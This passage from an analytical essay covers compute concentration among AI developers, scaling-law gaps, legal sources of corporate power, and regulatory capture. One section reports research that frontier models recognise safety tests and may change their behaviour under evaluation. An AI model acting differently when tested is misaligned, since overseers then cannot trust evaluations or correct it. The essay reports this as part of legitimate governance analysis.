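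The paper measures performance by loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls as training compute C grows:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. More compute reduces the part above 1.7, but with steeply diminishing returns. Ten times as much compute cuts that part by only 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times as much.

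Both developers benefit from the yearly factor of 3.9 for hardware and algorithms. The leader also raises its spending 3.6 times a year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 14. If both start with C₀ operations, the difference in loss after t years is

gap(t) = 1070 × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

With C₀ at 10²⁰, the gap starts at zero, peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, even though the leader is by then spending some 340,000 times as much as the meek developer. The gap shrinks towards zero because both terms do. The leader could not keep increasing its spending at this rate for long, since by the twentieth year a single model would cost about as much as the world economy produces in a year. If its spending slows, the meek developer catches up sooner.

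A small gap in loss can still mean a long delay. After ten years, the meek developer reaches the loss that the leader reached after about five, and after twenty years, the loss that the leader reached after ten. The delay keeps growing while the difference in loss shrinks toward zero, so the lead widens when measured in time.

The result also requires that both developers learn from the same fixed body of text, that they share all algorithmic progress, and that loss reflects useful ability. Gundlach and colleagues admit that the model may fail where developers train on synthetic data or through trial and error, since a model can then learn things that human text does not contain. Their own data give the result mixed support, with better evidence that good models can be used cheaply than that they can be trained with little compute. The best models available at a fixed price per word have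 moved closer to the best models overall. Among models with a fixed number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

### Tasks with a ceiling and tasks without one

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a sequel from the same group at MIT, finds that whether the gap between leader and follower closes depends on the metric. The gap closes on a metric with a ceiling, such as a score that cannot exceed 100%, because both end up near the ceiling. It generally persists on a metric without one.

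The exception is a metric that rises extremely slowly. In the paper, the gap closes if the metric grows more slowly than log log C. Suppose the leader's compute grows as b^t and the follower's as a^t. Their logarithms, t log b and t log a, keep moving apart. Taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference, log(log b / log a), so a metric that grows at least as fast as log log C preserves a gap.

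Software work can fall on either side of this boundary. If an engineer gives a model jobs that would take a person an hour and wants them done correctly, the ceiling is a 100% success rate. An engineer may instead want to hand over the longest possible job. The research organisation METR measures this length by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The table is calculated from the constants in the paper's illustration, in which the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months and the follower takes the same path at 55% of the speed.

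| Years after an equal start | Success on one-hour tasks, leader | Success on one-hour tasks, follower | Time horizon, leader | Time horizon, follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 69% | 37 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97% | about 14,000 hours | 68 hours |

After ten years, the first engineer has little reason to pay for the leader's model. The second engineer can give that model a project that would take a person seven years, while the follower's model can handle less than two weeks of work. Fogelson and colleagues stress that their curves are stylised and not forecasts. A shorter doubling time would close the first engineer's gap sooner and widen the second's.

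Some dangerous uses also have a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the steps of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a more capable model adds little. Other uses, such as breaking into many computer systems at once, have no obvious ceiling. Where only rank counts, as when a government gives a contract to the best model, the leader can win every time with a tiny advantage.

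### The leader's share of the gains

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and a developer can build a more capable model on the same budget (the performance effect). The largest spender also benefits from the performance effect, so it is likely to reach new capabilities first.

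Suppose one developer has $1 billion to spend on training and another has $10 million. If the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, the smaller developer needs about three years and five months before it can build what the larger one can build today. Meanwhile, the larger one applies the same improvements to its own budget and reaches capabilities nobody has had before. It may use this time to prepare defences against misuse. Gundlach and colleagues call this a "governance window" and warn that a small group can also use it to gain power.

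AI-run research could make the interval longer. If a leader's models find better training methods and the leader keeps them secret, the assumption that everyone shares algorithmic progress fails. Suppose the meek developer's algorithms improve by a factor of only 1.5 a year while the leader's still improve by a factor of 2.8. In the equation above, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.37 instead of 0.20, and is still about 0.25 after ten years. The gap still closes eventually if some progress continues to reach everyone, but a gap that takes decades to close may outlast the companies and laws involved.

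The measured lags do not yet show the leaders pulling away. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, while AISI's fell. But these estimates leave out models that developers use only internally, so they would be slow to reflect a growing lead. If progress speeds up, the difference in capability also grows even when the lag stays at four months, because the leaders achieve more in that time.

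None of these forces redistributes the chips themselves. Even when a capability is widely available, a company with a hundred times as many chips as a rival can run a hundred times as many copies of the model. Fogelson and colleagues don't settle how much more that company would earn, but they expect it to vary by industry. A few chip owners could therefore keep much of their economic power even if everyone had equally good models.

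### What the length of the lead means for regulation

Suppose a law requires the three leading closed developers to block requests for help with cyberattacks. If an open-weight model matches theirs four months later, an attacker can download it and remove its safeguards, and no developer can recall the copy. The law has delayed attackers by four months, which is useful if hospitals and software makers use that time to fix known flaws. To keep the capability out of circulation for longer, a government would also have to regulate the open-weight developers, some of them abroad, or the owners of the chips that run their models. Limiting only a few firms can also shift power to an unrestricted competitor, if customers who dislike the restrictions move to it.

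A long lead makes the same law matter more. If nobody else can match the three developers for five years, the law covers everyone who can offer the capability throughout that period. Without it, those three companies alone would decide for five years who may use the capability and for what.

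## Whether the power is natural or made by law

The overshadowing argument is about whether the law can restrain the few firms that already hold the chips, money and skill. A line of American legal scholarship holds that property, contract and company law gave these firms much of that control in the first place. If that is right, a government that leaves the AI industry alone is still taking part in it, because its courts and police keep everyone else away from the chips.

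### Hale's bag of peanuts

*Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) replies to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to keep the peace, enforce contracts and otherwise use little coercion. Hale observes that a state protecting property not only prevents violence but also forces non-owners to leave a thing alone when they would use it peacefully. The owner can lift that prohibition and charge for doing so, which is why people pay five cents for a bag of peanuts. No law forbids a worker without property to eat, but property law forbids him to eat any of the food that exists, or to use anyone's land or machines to produce his own. He takes a job to get some of those prohibitions lifted.

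A start-up without chips is in much the same position. No law forbids it to train a frontier model, but it needs the owner's consent to use any existing data centre, and it cannot make the chips itself. In the case of the 20% cap, Firm A could turn away its rivals because the police would have removed any engineer who walked in and started a training run.

In Hale's account, owners, customers and workers can all threaten to withhold something. Customers can keep their money, which is also a legal power, and workers can refuse to work, a power "neither created nor destroyed by the law". Each person's income depends on the relative strength of these threats. Hale writes that moving control of a factory from its owner to officials or a union would only change who exercises the legal constraint, though people might end up with more or less practical freedom.

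He also offers a way to judge rules that apply only to the rich. A streetcar conductor who hands one passenger $4.95 in change and another five cents seems unfair only if we don't know that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. A tax on the largest chip owners can look just as arbitrary if we ignore what property law first gave them.

According to the essay *Are Markets Coercive?*, progressive legal scholars and post-liberal conservatives both quote Hale today to condemn capitalism. But Hale himself insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it, so his argument leaves open whether Firm A deserves its chips.

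### How an asset becomes capital

Hale explains how ownership gives power over others. Pistor, in *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of her book *The Code of Capital* (2019), explains how lawyers make that power last. In her account, capital consists of an asset and a legal code. The code is a handful of devices, such as contract, collateral, corporate and bankruptcy law, that can give an asset four attributes.

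Priority lets a lender who took a data centre's chips as security seize them before other creditors if the owner goes bankrupt. Durability keeps the assets together over time, so if the owner is a corporation, its shareholders' personal creditors cannot seize the chips. Universality makes these rights enforceable against people who never agreed to them. Convertibility lets a holder exchange an asset for state money when private buyers have disappeared, which matters more for financial assets than for chips.

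Pistor grants that two parties can keep a simple bargain without a court. But a third party that wants the same chips has no reason to respect that bargain, so the state's power of enforcement becomes necessary.

In *Between Truth and Power*, Cohen (2019) describes how such law develops gradually as companies, lawyers and lobbyists pursue their own interests, without anyone planning the whole. She draws on the historian Morton Horwitz, who showed that nineteenth-century American judges came to treat the common law as a tool for promoting commerce. By the time of the major constitutional fights over economic regulation, Cohen writes, private law had already set the distribution of wealth and power from which both sides started. But she argues that in countries with a stable rule of law, powerful actors must also honour certain principles, so law is not merely an instrument of the strong.

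### What each legal form gives an AI company

The weights of a closed model are a file that is easy to copy. Trade secrecy law lets the developer sue an employee who takes the weights or a competitor that knowingly uses them. Cohen describes how American courts also developed the rule that a company owns what it hires people to invent, which covers the training methods its researchers devise. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, quotes the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, who says that trade-secret laws often shield technology companies from public review. Without these laws, a thief would still need chips to run the model, and the developer could still encrypt the weights and restrict access to them. But the developer could trust fewer employees and partners with them.

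A patent on a chip lets its owner stop others from making or selling the invention, usually for twenty years from the application, even if they invented it independently. According to Cohen, American courts rejected an old rule that had let competitors use an idle patent for a reasonable royalty. Companies could then build large portfolios and decide alone whether anyone used them. If Nvidia's patents vanished, a newcomer could copy the designs they describe. It would still need software to match CUDA and manufacturing capacity at TSMC, which are probably the greater obstacles.

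Cloud contracts matter most to developers that own little hardware. Anthropic's power over the chips in Colossus 1 consists largely of SpaceX's promise to let it use them. Without an enforceable contract, whoever controls the building decides who uses the chips. Contracts also govern a cloud company's customers. Marciniak calls this private governance, because terms of service can decide what research a customer may do or when it loses its account. A provider could cut off a customer without a contract, since that takes only a technician, but it could not commit the customer to years of payments.

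Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If OpenAI went bankrupt owing $200 billion, Nvidia could lose its reported $30 billion stake, but creditors could not pursue Nvidia for the unpaid debts merely because it held shares. Its reported guarantee for OpenAI's data centres is a separate matter. Without limited liability, few investors would put money into a company whose debts or accidents could ruin them. Google and Meta could still pay for data centres from their existing profits, so younger developers would suffer more.

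A data centre also needs land, and public bodies decide whether it gets planning permission and a grid connection. Marciniak reports that limited grid capacity has delayed housing in parts of London where data centres compete for connections. Ohio has introduced special electricity tariffs for data centres so that they bear more of the risk of building the infrastructure they need. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of a data centre in Cerrillos to include its effects on the climate. A company that is refused a grid connection might generate its own electricity, but it would normally need permits for the power plant too.

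Subsidies and tax concessions give a company money or cheaper inputs. How much power they create depends on what the company would have done without them, which Marciniak calls the question of additionality. If a hyperscaler would have built the same data centre anyway, the subsidy adds to its profits but not to the world's compute. A smaller developer that could not otherwise build may owe its position to the subsidy.

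### Copyright and the price of training data

Training on a book normally involves copying it, which the copyright owner has the right to forbid. American law makes an exception for fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. If the use is fair, the developer can copy the book without permission or a license fee. Otherwise, the owner can refuse or set a price. The owner's bargaining power over developers therefore depends on whether the law treats the copying as fair use.

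Cohen (2018), in *The biopolitical public domain*, argues that commercial practice treats personal data as raw material "there for the taking". Many technology companies took a similar view of the web, claiming they could lawfully scrape it for training data. Veitch wrote that no legal finding had yet contradicted that claim. In 2025, American trial courts issued mixed rulings on copying for AI training.

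In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to train a search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters' legal database. The tool did not generate text, so the case is an imperfect guide to language models. But if other courts require permission in the same way, a developer will have to buy a licence, and an owner that sells a competing product can refuse to sell one.

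In June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco held that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them. He refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement did not require it to withdraw any model.

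The cost of a book therefore depends heavily on how a developer gets it. If buying and scanning a copy costs $20, half a million books cost $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. At the settlement's rate, they cost $1.5 billion, or 150 times as much. That was about a third of Anthropic's revenue for 2025. Anthropic could pay it because investors expected the company to grow, but the same bill would have bankrupted most start-ups.

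Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He too ruled for the developer on training, but only because the thirteen authors had presented too little evidence of market harm. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model could flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected a similar argument. Under Chhabria's approach, a developer cannot know in advance whether it will have to pay, and a company with a large legal budget can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than a company with a small one.

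Some record companies have settled their lawsuits against AI song generators by granting them licences. Universal Music settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno a month later. The record companies gained a say in which services may use their recordings and on what terms, and a newcomer that wants the same music must now also negotiate with them.

A rule that requires licences takes power from developers, but it does not necessarily help their smaller competitors. Suppose an archive charges a flat fee of $100 million a year. A developer with 100 million customers pays $1 per customer, while one with a million customers pays $100. Developers that trained before the rule took effect may also keep the benefit of the earlier copying. A rule that allows training on lawfully bought copies without a licence is easier on newcomers, but authors lose the power to refuse.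 None of these outcomes is secure, because trial-court rulings do not bind other courts and appeals can change them.

### Advantages that survive a change in law

Some advantages depend far less on legal rights. TSMC can produce working chips in volume because of its machines and what its engineers have learned by running them. If Taiwan cancelled all of TSMC's patents tomorrow, Samsung's factories would turn out no more usable chips the next day. Hale's account allows for this kind of power. He treats the worker's ability to withhold labour as independent of the law, and a worker with a rare skill can withhold a great deal.

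But the skill belongs to people, and the law affects which company benefits from it. California refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher there can leave one AI laboratory for another, but trade secret law still limits what she may use in the new job.

Installed chips are also a physical advantage, but a short-lived one. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year and OpenAI added no chips, its share would fall from about 10.9% at the end of 2025 to 3.6% a year later and 1.2% after two years. OpenAI needs contracts, investors and grid connections to add chips. The objection is therefore much stronger for a foundry with decades of experience than for a developer that rents its chips.

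### Whether law can undo what it made

Veitch accepts that law helped to create the power of AI companies but doubts that it can take the power back. He argues that legal institutions have regularly furthered unaccountable power, even in countries that respect the rule of law. His starkest example is English law, which until the 1990s let a husband rape his wife without legal consequence. He grants that this law changed and that AI law might change too, but argues that changing AI law would mean discarding the elements of modern law that maintain the capitalist economy, including property and individual legal personality.

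A state can remove a power created by law without abolishing the wider institution it belongs to. England ended the husband's immunity without abolishing marriage or property. Pistor gives larger examples from property law. Rural land in Britain lost its special legal durability in the late nineteenth century, and the abolition of slavery wiped out a valuable asset for slaveholders, while capitalism continued. But American slaveholders gave up their legal power only after a civil war, so a power created by law can still be hard to remove. Pistor also points out that companies can often choose which country's law governs their assets. A right that one state cancels may survive if another state will enforce it.

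Veitch's second reason for doubt is that, as AI systems act more independently, the distinction between legal and illegal conduct stops applying to them, because a program does not fear punishment. But the law can still act on the people or companies behind a program, just as courts can make a horse's owner pay for the damage it does. In June 2026, for example, the US government wrote to Anthropic, which switched off its model Claude Fable 5. Veitch's point is stronger for software with no single operator, such as the agents he cites that handle their own funds and run on blockchains, which are networks of computers that no one company controls. Those computers also have owners, but a court might have to find thousands of them in dozens of countries.

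### A month without enforcement

Suppose a state announces that, for one month, its courts will not hear claims under an AI developer's contracts or claims that someone has stolen the developer's trade secrets. Ordinary property and criminal law still apply, so nobody may break into the developer's buildings. The developer owns a fifth of the chips it uses and rents the rest for $2 billion a month. It normally takes in $3 billion a month, $1 billion from subscribers who pay in advance and $2 billion from businesses that pay afterwards.

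Very little changes on the first day. The developer still runs its models on its own chips, and it can cut off subscribers who stop paying without going to court. Its staff keep coming to work as long as it pays them promptly. If half of the business revenue does not arrive, the developer still receives $2 billion, which is enough to pay for its rented chips in advance but not to pay salaries as well. It can pay the salaries from its reserves and stop serving the businesses that have not paid.

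The owners of the rented chips could now rent them to a higher bidder. Most would probably hesitate, because they would lose a customer with years left on its lease and frighten their other customers. An owner that also develops frontier models would have more reason to take the chips back. The developer renting them could not easily replace them, since no one would sign a long lease or lend it billions on a promise that no court would enforce.

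An employee might also copy the weights for a competitor. When the month ends, a court may be able to order the competitor to stop using them, but if the employee has published them, no order can make them secret again. A month without trade secrecy could therefore do permanent damage, unlike a month without enforceable leases, which might do hardly any.

Much of this calm depends on everyone knowing that the courts will return. If the state withdrew enforcement indefinitely, the developer would have to demand payment in advance, buy chips instead of renting them and move its contracts to another country's law. Pistor describes similar behaviour where legal institutions are weak and the wealthy rely on physical force, foreign bank accounts or foreign courts. Google, which has its own chips, would have less to change than a developer that rents most of its chips. If the state withdrew contract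 enforcement from all AI companies, those that rent chips would suffer first, and control of compute could become even more concentrated.

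## The argument that strong actors outweigh formal rules

Even if the law gave AI companies much of their power, a legislature that wants some of it back now has to deal with companies that already hold it. According to the overshadowing argument, the legislature will usually lose. The argument runs as follows:

1. A formal rule binds a powerful actor only if somebody enforces it.
2. Enforcement depends on bodies that the actor can influence or outlast, or that know less than the actor does.
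3. The stakes are high enough to justify whatever the influence costs.
4. So when a rule conflicts with a powerful actor's interests, the rule yields.

A strong actor can overcome a rule without bribing anyone. Legislators may weaken the rule before it passes, officials may leave it unenforced, or the actor may break it and pay a fine smaller than the profit.

### Parchment barriers

In *Federalist No. 48* (1788), James Madison argued that marking out the powers of each branch of government in a constitution was not enough to keep the branches within them. He called such provisions "parchment barriers". Virginia and Pennsylvania had both separated the branches in their constitutions, but in both states the legislature had repeatedly taken decisions that belonged to the courts or the executive. Madison concluded that each branch also needed practical means of defending itself.

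The legal scholar Daryl Levinson, in *Parchment and Politics* (2011), asks why powerful actors ever obey constitutions. A president commands an army and a court does not, so force can't explain why the president obeys the court. Some rules evidently bind even the strongest actor in a country, which would be impossible if every rule needed an enforcer stronger than the people it binds.

Levinson argues that people often have their own reasons to keep to an arrangement. A settled rule lets them coordinate, just as drivers benefit from all keeping to the same side of the road. A party in office may respect limits because it expects to need them in opposition. People also build careers and plans around an institution and then resist changing it. A developer that wanted to defy a shutdown order would need its cloud providers, banks and staff to defy it too.

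These reasons can weaken. A party that never expects to lose office has little reason to want limits on those in office, and a developer that expects a permanent lead has less reason to care about its future dealings with regulators. A rule can bind a powerful actor without a stronger enforcer, as long as enough people expect one another to act on it, so the premise about enforcement is too simple.

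### Influencing and outlasting the regulator

Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses a dollar, too little to justify fighting the rule, while each firm gains $20 million and can afford a full-time staff to defend it. George Stigler based *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) on this imbalance. He argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit, which is the idea behind the term regulatory capture. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the early 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned them and where trucks threatened the railways less.

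Stigler's theory of regulatory capture only partly supports the argument that strong actors outweigh formal rules, because captured rules are still enforced. The Civil Aeronautics Board strictly enforced its limits on entry against airlines that wanted to compete. In AI, the theory would predict rules that are hard on newcomers and easy on established developers. For example, a licence costing $50 million per model would be a minor expense for a company that spends billions on compute, but it would shut out most start-ups. Lobbying records on AI bills since 2024 are one place to look for this pattern.

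The theory also does not easily explain why Congress opened the airline market in 1978 although most of the large carriers objected, or why the board closed a few years later. If the industry had fully controlled the board, it should have been able to keep it open.

A company that cannot change a rule may be able to outlast its enforcement. The US government brought a monopoly case against IBM in 1969 and dropped it in 1982, by which time the computer industry had changed. Delay helps an AI company even more. If the world's AI compute triples every year, it grows 27-fold during a three-year lawsuit, and any remedy applies to a very different market from the one in which the case began.

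Regulators can also be fragile. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that a British minister set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute without legislation, and that its mandate changed twice in fifteen months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices that use AI, has lost about 15% of its workforce while the number of devices keeps growing. But the FDA has been regulating since 1906, long before any frontier developer existed, and it can still order a product off the market.

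### Overseers who cannot judge what they oversee

Even an honest, permanent and well-funded regulator may be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous, and then it has to rely on what the developer says. Two papers from 2026 argue that this problem is more fundamental than a lack of information.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume, usually implicitly, that overseers can independently evaluate those they oversee. Oversight of central banks depends on this ability. Legislators may not follow a bank's reasoning, but with help from staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint another. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work.

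The paper then considers an AI system far more capable than any human institution, to which governments have given a limited role in governing. People could not follow the reasoning it published, assess its answers to their questions, or tell when to punish it. These checks would fail together because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system. The paper concludes that four of six requirements for acceptable authority fail for structural reasons. It argues that better institutional design could repair two of these failures, but that the other two need new political theory. This is a conceptual argument about a hypothetical system, so it establishes little about today's companies.

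*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies the same six requirements to existing arrangements. For example, people must be able to understand the reasons for a decision and contest it, and someone must be able to correct or stop the system. The table lists five arrangements, ordered by how capable the AI is relative to its overseers, and shows how many of the six requirements Rost rates as strained or failing in each.

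| Arrangement | Strained or failing, out of six | Main obstacle to oversight | Would disclosure remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US criminal sentencing | 3 | The method is a trade secret | Yes |
| FDA approval of AI medical devices | 1 | More than 1,250 devices to watch | Partly |
| EU AI Act | 3 | Standards bodies turn political terms into technical ones | Partly |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 | Models can behave differently under test | No |
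| Developers' voluntary commitments | 6 | The developer writes, runs and interprets the tests | No |

A court that obtained the sentencing formula could have a statistician check it. Frontier models are harder to check. Research that Rost cites found that they can recognise a safety test with nearly 80% accuracy and may adjust their behaviour, so an inspector with full access to such a model might still not know how it will behave in use. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but an evaluator who finds no dangerous capability in a model has not ruled one out.

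The ratings are one person's judgements, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses. The most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions around them, so it is unclear which of the two causes the strain. Without the voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show no clear trend. The FDA does best although it regulates more complex products than the sentencing courts do.

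These papers are also hard to use in support of the overshadowing argument, because they are mainly about the gap between an overseer and an AI system, while the argument depends on a gap between the overseer and the company. If a model hides a capability from everyone, its developer doesn't know about it either and gains no advantage over the regulator. The developer does know more than the regulator about its own training methods, failed tests and plans, though the regulator can learn some of that from former employees or competitors.

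A regulator's ignorance also doesn't always favour the company. Uncertainty helps the developer when a model may go on sale unless the regulator proves it dangerous. The FDA instead makes the manufacturer show that a device is safe and effective. For devices that keep changing after approval, it can agree in advance which changes are acceptable, and any other change triggers a new review. The manufacturer still supplies most of the evidence, but it has a reason to make that evidence convincing. Rost also points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system.

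### The price of influence

The premise that the stakes justify any cost is easiest to examine in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In each period, a small elite and a large number of citizens compete to decide economic policy and the next period's political system. The elite buys its power. If S is the elite's total spending and φ is the influence that a dollar buys, its power is

P(elite) = φ × S

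The citizens' power is

P(citizens) = ω + η

where ω is a random term for how well they happen to organise, and η is the advantage that democratic rules give them. Without democracy, η is zero. The citizens could also buy influence, but in the model they don't, because each of them has far less to gain than each member of the elite.

The elite wins if φS is at least ω + η, so its chances depend on its lead, φS − η. Let f be the rate at which a larger lead raises the chance of winning, and W what winning is worth to one member, both now and in the future. Members keep spending until another dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

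φ × f(φS − η) × W = 1

The same equation holds without democracy, with η at zero. Since φ and W have not changed, f must also be the same in both cases. Under the model's assumptions about the shape of f, the lead must then be the same too, which gives

S(with democracy) = S(without democracy) + η/φ

The elite increases its spending just enough to cancel the citizens' gain, so the probability of each economic policy stays the same even though the political rules have changed.

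Suppose the elite is five AI firms, $10 million buys one unit of influence, and a reform gives citizens five units. The firms can offset the reform by spending another $50 million, or $10 million each. If they spent $80 million before the reform, they led by eight units. Afterwards they spend $130 million, which buys 13 units, still eight more than the citizens' five.

To see why they stop there, suppose that winning is worth $200 million to each firm and that the chances are as follows.

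| Lead in units | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 30% | 44% | 56% | 65% | 72% | 78% | 82% |

A unit that costs $10 million is worth buying if it raises a firm's chance of winning by at least five percentage points. The eighth unit of lead adds six points and the ninth adds only four, so the firms stop at eight. The reform cuts the lead to three units, where one more adds 14 points, so the firms buy more until the lead is back to eight.

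A larger reform can even backfire. Each firm spends an extra $10 million under the reform, and avoiding that cost in later years is part of what it fights for. Doubling the reform to ten units doubles the cost and gives the firms more reason to fight.

In the model, a smaller elite is also more likely to win, because each member keeps a larger share of the gain and is willing to spend more to secure it. If five firms held the compute instead of fifty, they would therefore be politically stronger as a group, even if their combined wealth were the same.

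### When the money runs out

Full cancellation is a special case. The next table keeps the same chances and adds a spending cap to the five-unit reform. The cap's effect follows from the same arithmetic, although Acemoglu and Robinson do not model one.

| Second measure | Lead at which firms stop | Chance of winning | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 78% | $130 million |
| A unit of influence costs $15 million | 6 | 65% | $165 million |
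| Winning is worth $100 million to each firm | 5 | 56% | $100 million |
| The firms may spend at most $90 million | 4 | 44% | $90 million |

A ban on officials taking jobs with the firms they regulate could make influence costlier. Stronger competition could make a favourable rule worth less to firms, since they could not keep the profit from it. A spending cap is harder to arrange in the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down most limits on campaign spending since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). Cancellation is also incomplete if influence costs more as a firm buys more of it, as it would if firms won over the most sympathetic legislators first.

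If the reform is large enough, the firms may give up altogether, because no single firm will pay to close a huge gap if it expects the others to stay out. But if each expects the others to fight, the old outcome can persist under the same rules, so which outcome occurs may depend on what the firms expect of each other.

The paper's historical examples fit this pattern. After the American Civil War, the South abolished slavery and enfranchised former slaves, but landowners kept their plantations and used violence, disenfranchisement and limits on movement to keep labour cheap for almost another century. England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and was followed by the end of established trading monopolies, so the old elite lost both formal power and some of the income that paid for its actual power. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate their model with these cases but do not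 test it on them. They also acknowledge that cross-country studies disagree about how much democracy changes economic policy.

An extension of the model, closer to ordinary lawmaking, assumes that a political system is harder to overturn than a policy. Democracy can then last for a long time while the elite keeps getting the policies it wants. An AI regulator could likewise survive for decades, with its statute intact, while the firms determine what it requires. However, the model does not support the claim that the stakes justify *any* cost. The firms in the example stop at eight units because the ninth would cost them more than they would gain from it.

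### Influence that nobody has to buy

*Politics and Markets* (1977) and *The Market as Prison* (1982), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, describe structural power, a kind of business influence that a cap on political spending would not affect. Governments need jobs and growth to stay in office. In a market economy these depend on investment, which officials can encourage but not command. If a new rule lowers expected profits, firms invest less as a matter of ordinary business, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials who foresee this drop the rule before anyone has lobbied them, an outcome known as a nondecision.

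AI investment has become large enough for American officials to worry about. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) attributes about 39% of US growth in the first nine months of 2025 to the investment categories most closely related to AI. That share overstates what the country would lose without AI, because companies would have bought some of the software and equipment anyway, and some of the money and electricity would have gone to other projects. Many of the chips are also imported, and buying an imported chip adds nothing directly to GDP because its price is added as investment and subtracted as an import. Still, a politician facing an election may pay more attention to the headline figure than to these corrections.

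A company's structural power depends on whether it can invest elsewhere. A company choosing between two countries for a data centre can ask both for concessions, but it cannot move the data centre once it is built. It can still threaten to take future projects elsewhere, so a government that wants more of them may treat the existing ones gently.

The 2008 financial crisis shows how much a powerful firm can depend on a government. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014), Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared how the two governments treated their healthiest large banks. HSBC earned most of its money outside Britain and could refuse the British government's capital. JPMorgan depended on the American market and its regulators, and it accepted American capital that it said it didn't need. A frontier AI developer with American chips, investors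 and customers depends on Washington somewhat as JPMorgan did, but it could refuse the demands of a small country that accounts for 1% of its sales, much as HSBC could refuse British capital.

### When business loses

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared and politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Business did worse on issues that had drawn public attention, such as executive pay. Once voters are watching, a politician can gain by opposing an industry, and the industry's access and technical knowledge count for less. In the model's terms, citizens organise better and each dollar buys less influence.

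This is a serious problem for the claim that rules always yield to strong actors, but voters' attention is limited. Voters near a data centre may be angry about their electricity bills and have no opinion on how a statute defines a frontier model. They may also stop watching once the statute has passed, when officials write the detailed rules and companies send experts to help.

The argument that strong actors outweigh formal rules also tends to treat those actors as a group with one interest. United, the largest airline, supported deregulation when Congress deregulated the industry. A chip maker gains from selling abroad, while a developer may gain if its foreign competitors cannot buy those chips. Legislators can use one company's money and expertise against another's. But this helps the public only if one side wants what the public needs, and most of the companies may agree on some questions,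 such as liability for damage.

Powerful actors also obey court rulings that seriously harm their interests. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, and he returned the mills the same day.

A defender of the overshadowing argument can reply that judges avoid giving orders they expect a president to ignore. The record of obedience would then include only the orders that powerful actors could tolerate. That is probably true of some famous cases, and it makes obedience weaker evidence than it looks. But Truman obeyed the steel ruling even though he had told the country that a stoppage would endanger its soldiers, and the strike that followed lasted 53 days.

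## Who writes the rules

Truman obeyed a court that was applying existing law. Since 2024, legislators have had to write much of the law on AI from scratch, and a company that dislikes a rule has its best chance of stopping it before it passes. If the overshadowing argument is right, such rules will give way when they conflict with the interests of the largest developers, because of the developers' influence. Governments did weaken or block several AI rules between 2024 and 2026, but it is much harder to show that companies' influence was the reason.

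### Two attempts to count capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Agenda-setting, or steering which questions officials take up, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of the information that reaches officials in 9. The industry's prestige and its influence over the media each came up in 7.

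Most of these experts worried about weak or absent regulation, rather than the strict rules against newcomers that Stigler described. Most doubted that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues call industry influence capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public interest. The experts named 14 goals that regulation should serve, so they might well disagree about which policies do harm. The researchers contacted no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so their counts reflect what informed outsiders had noticed.

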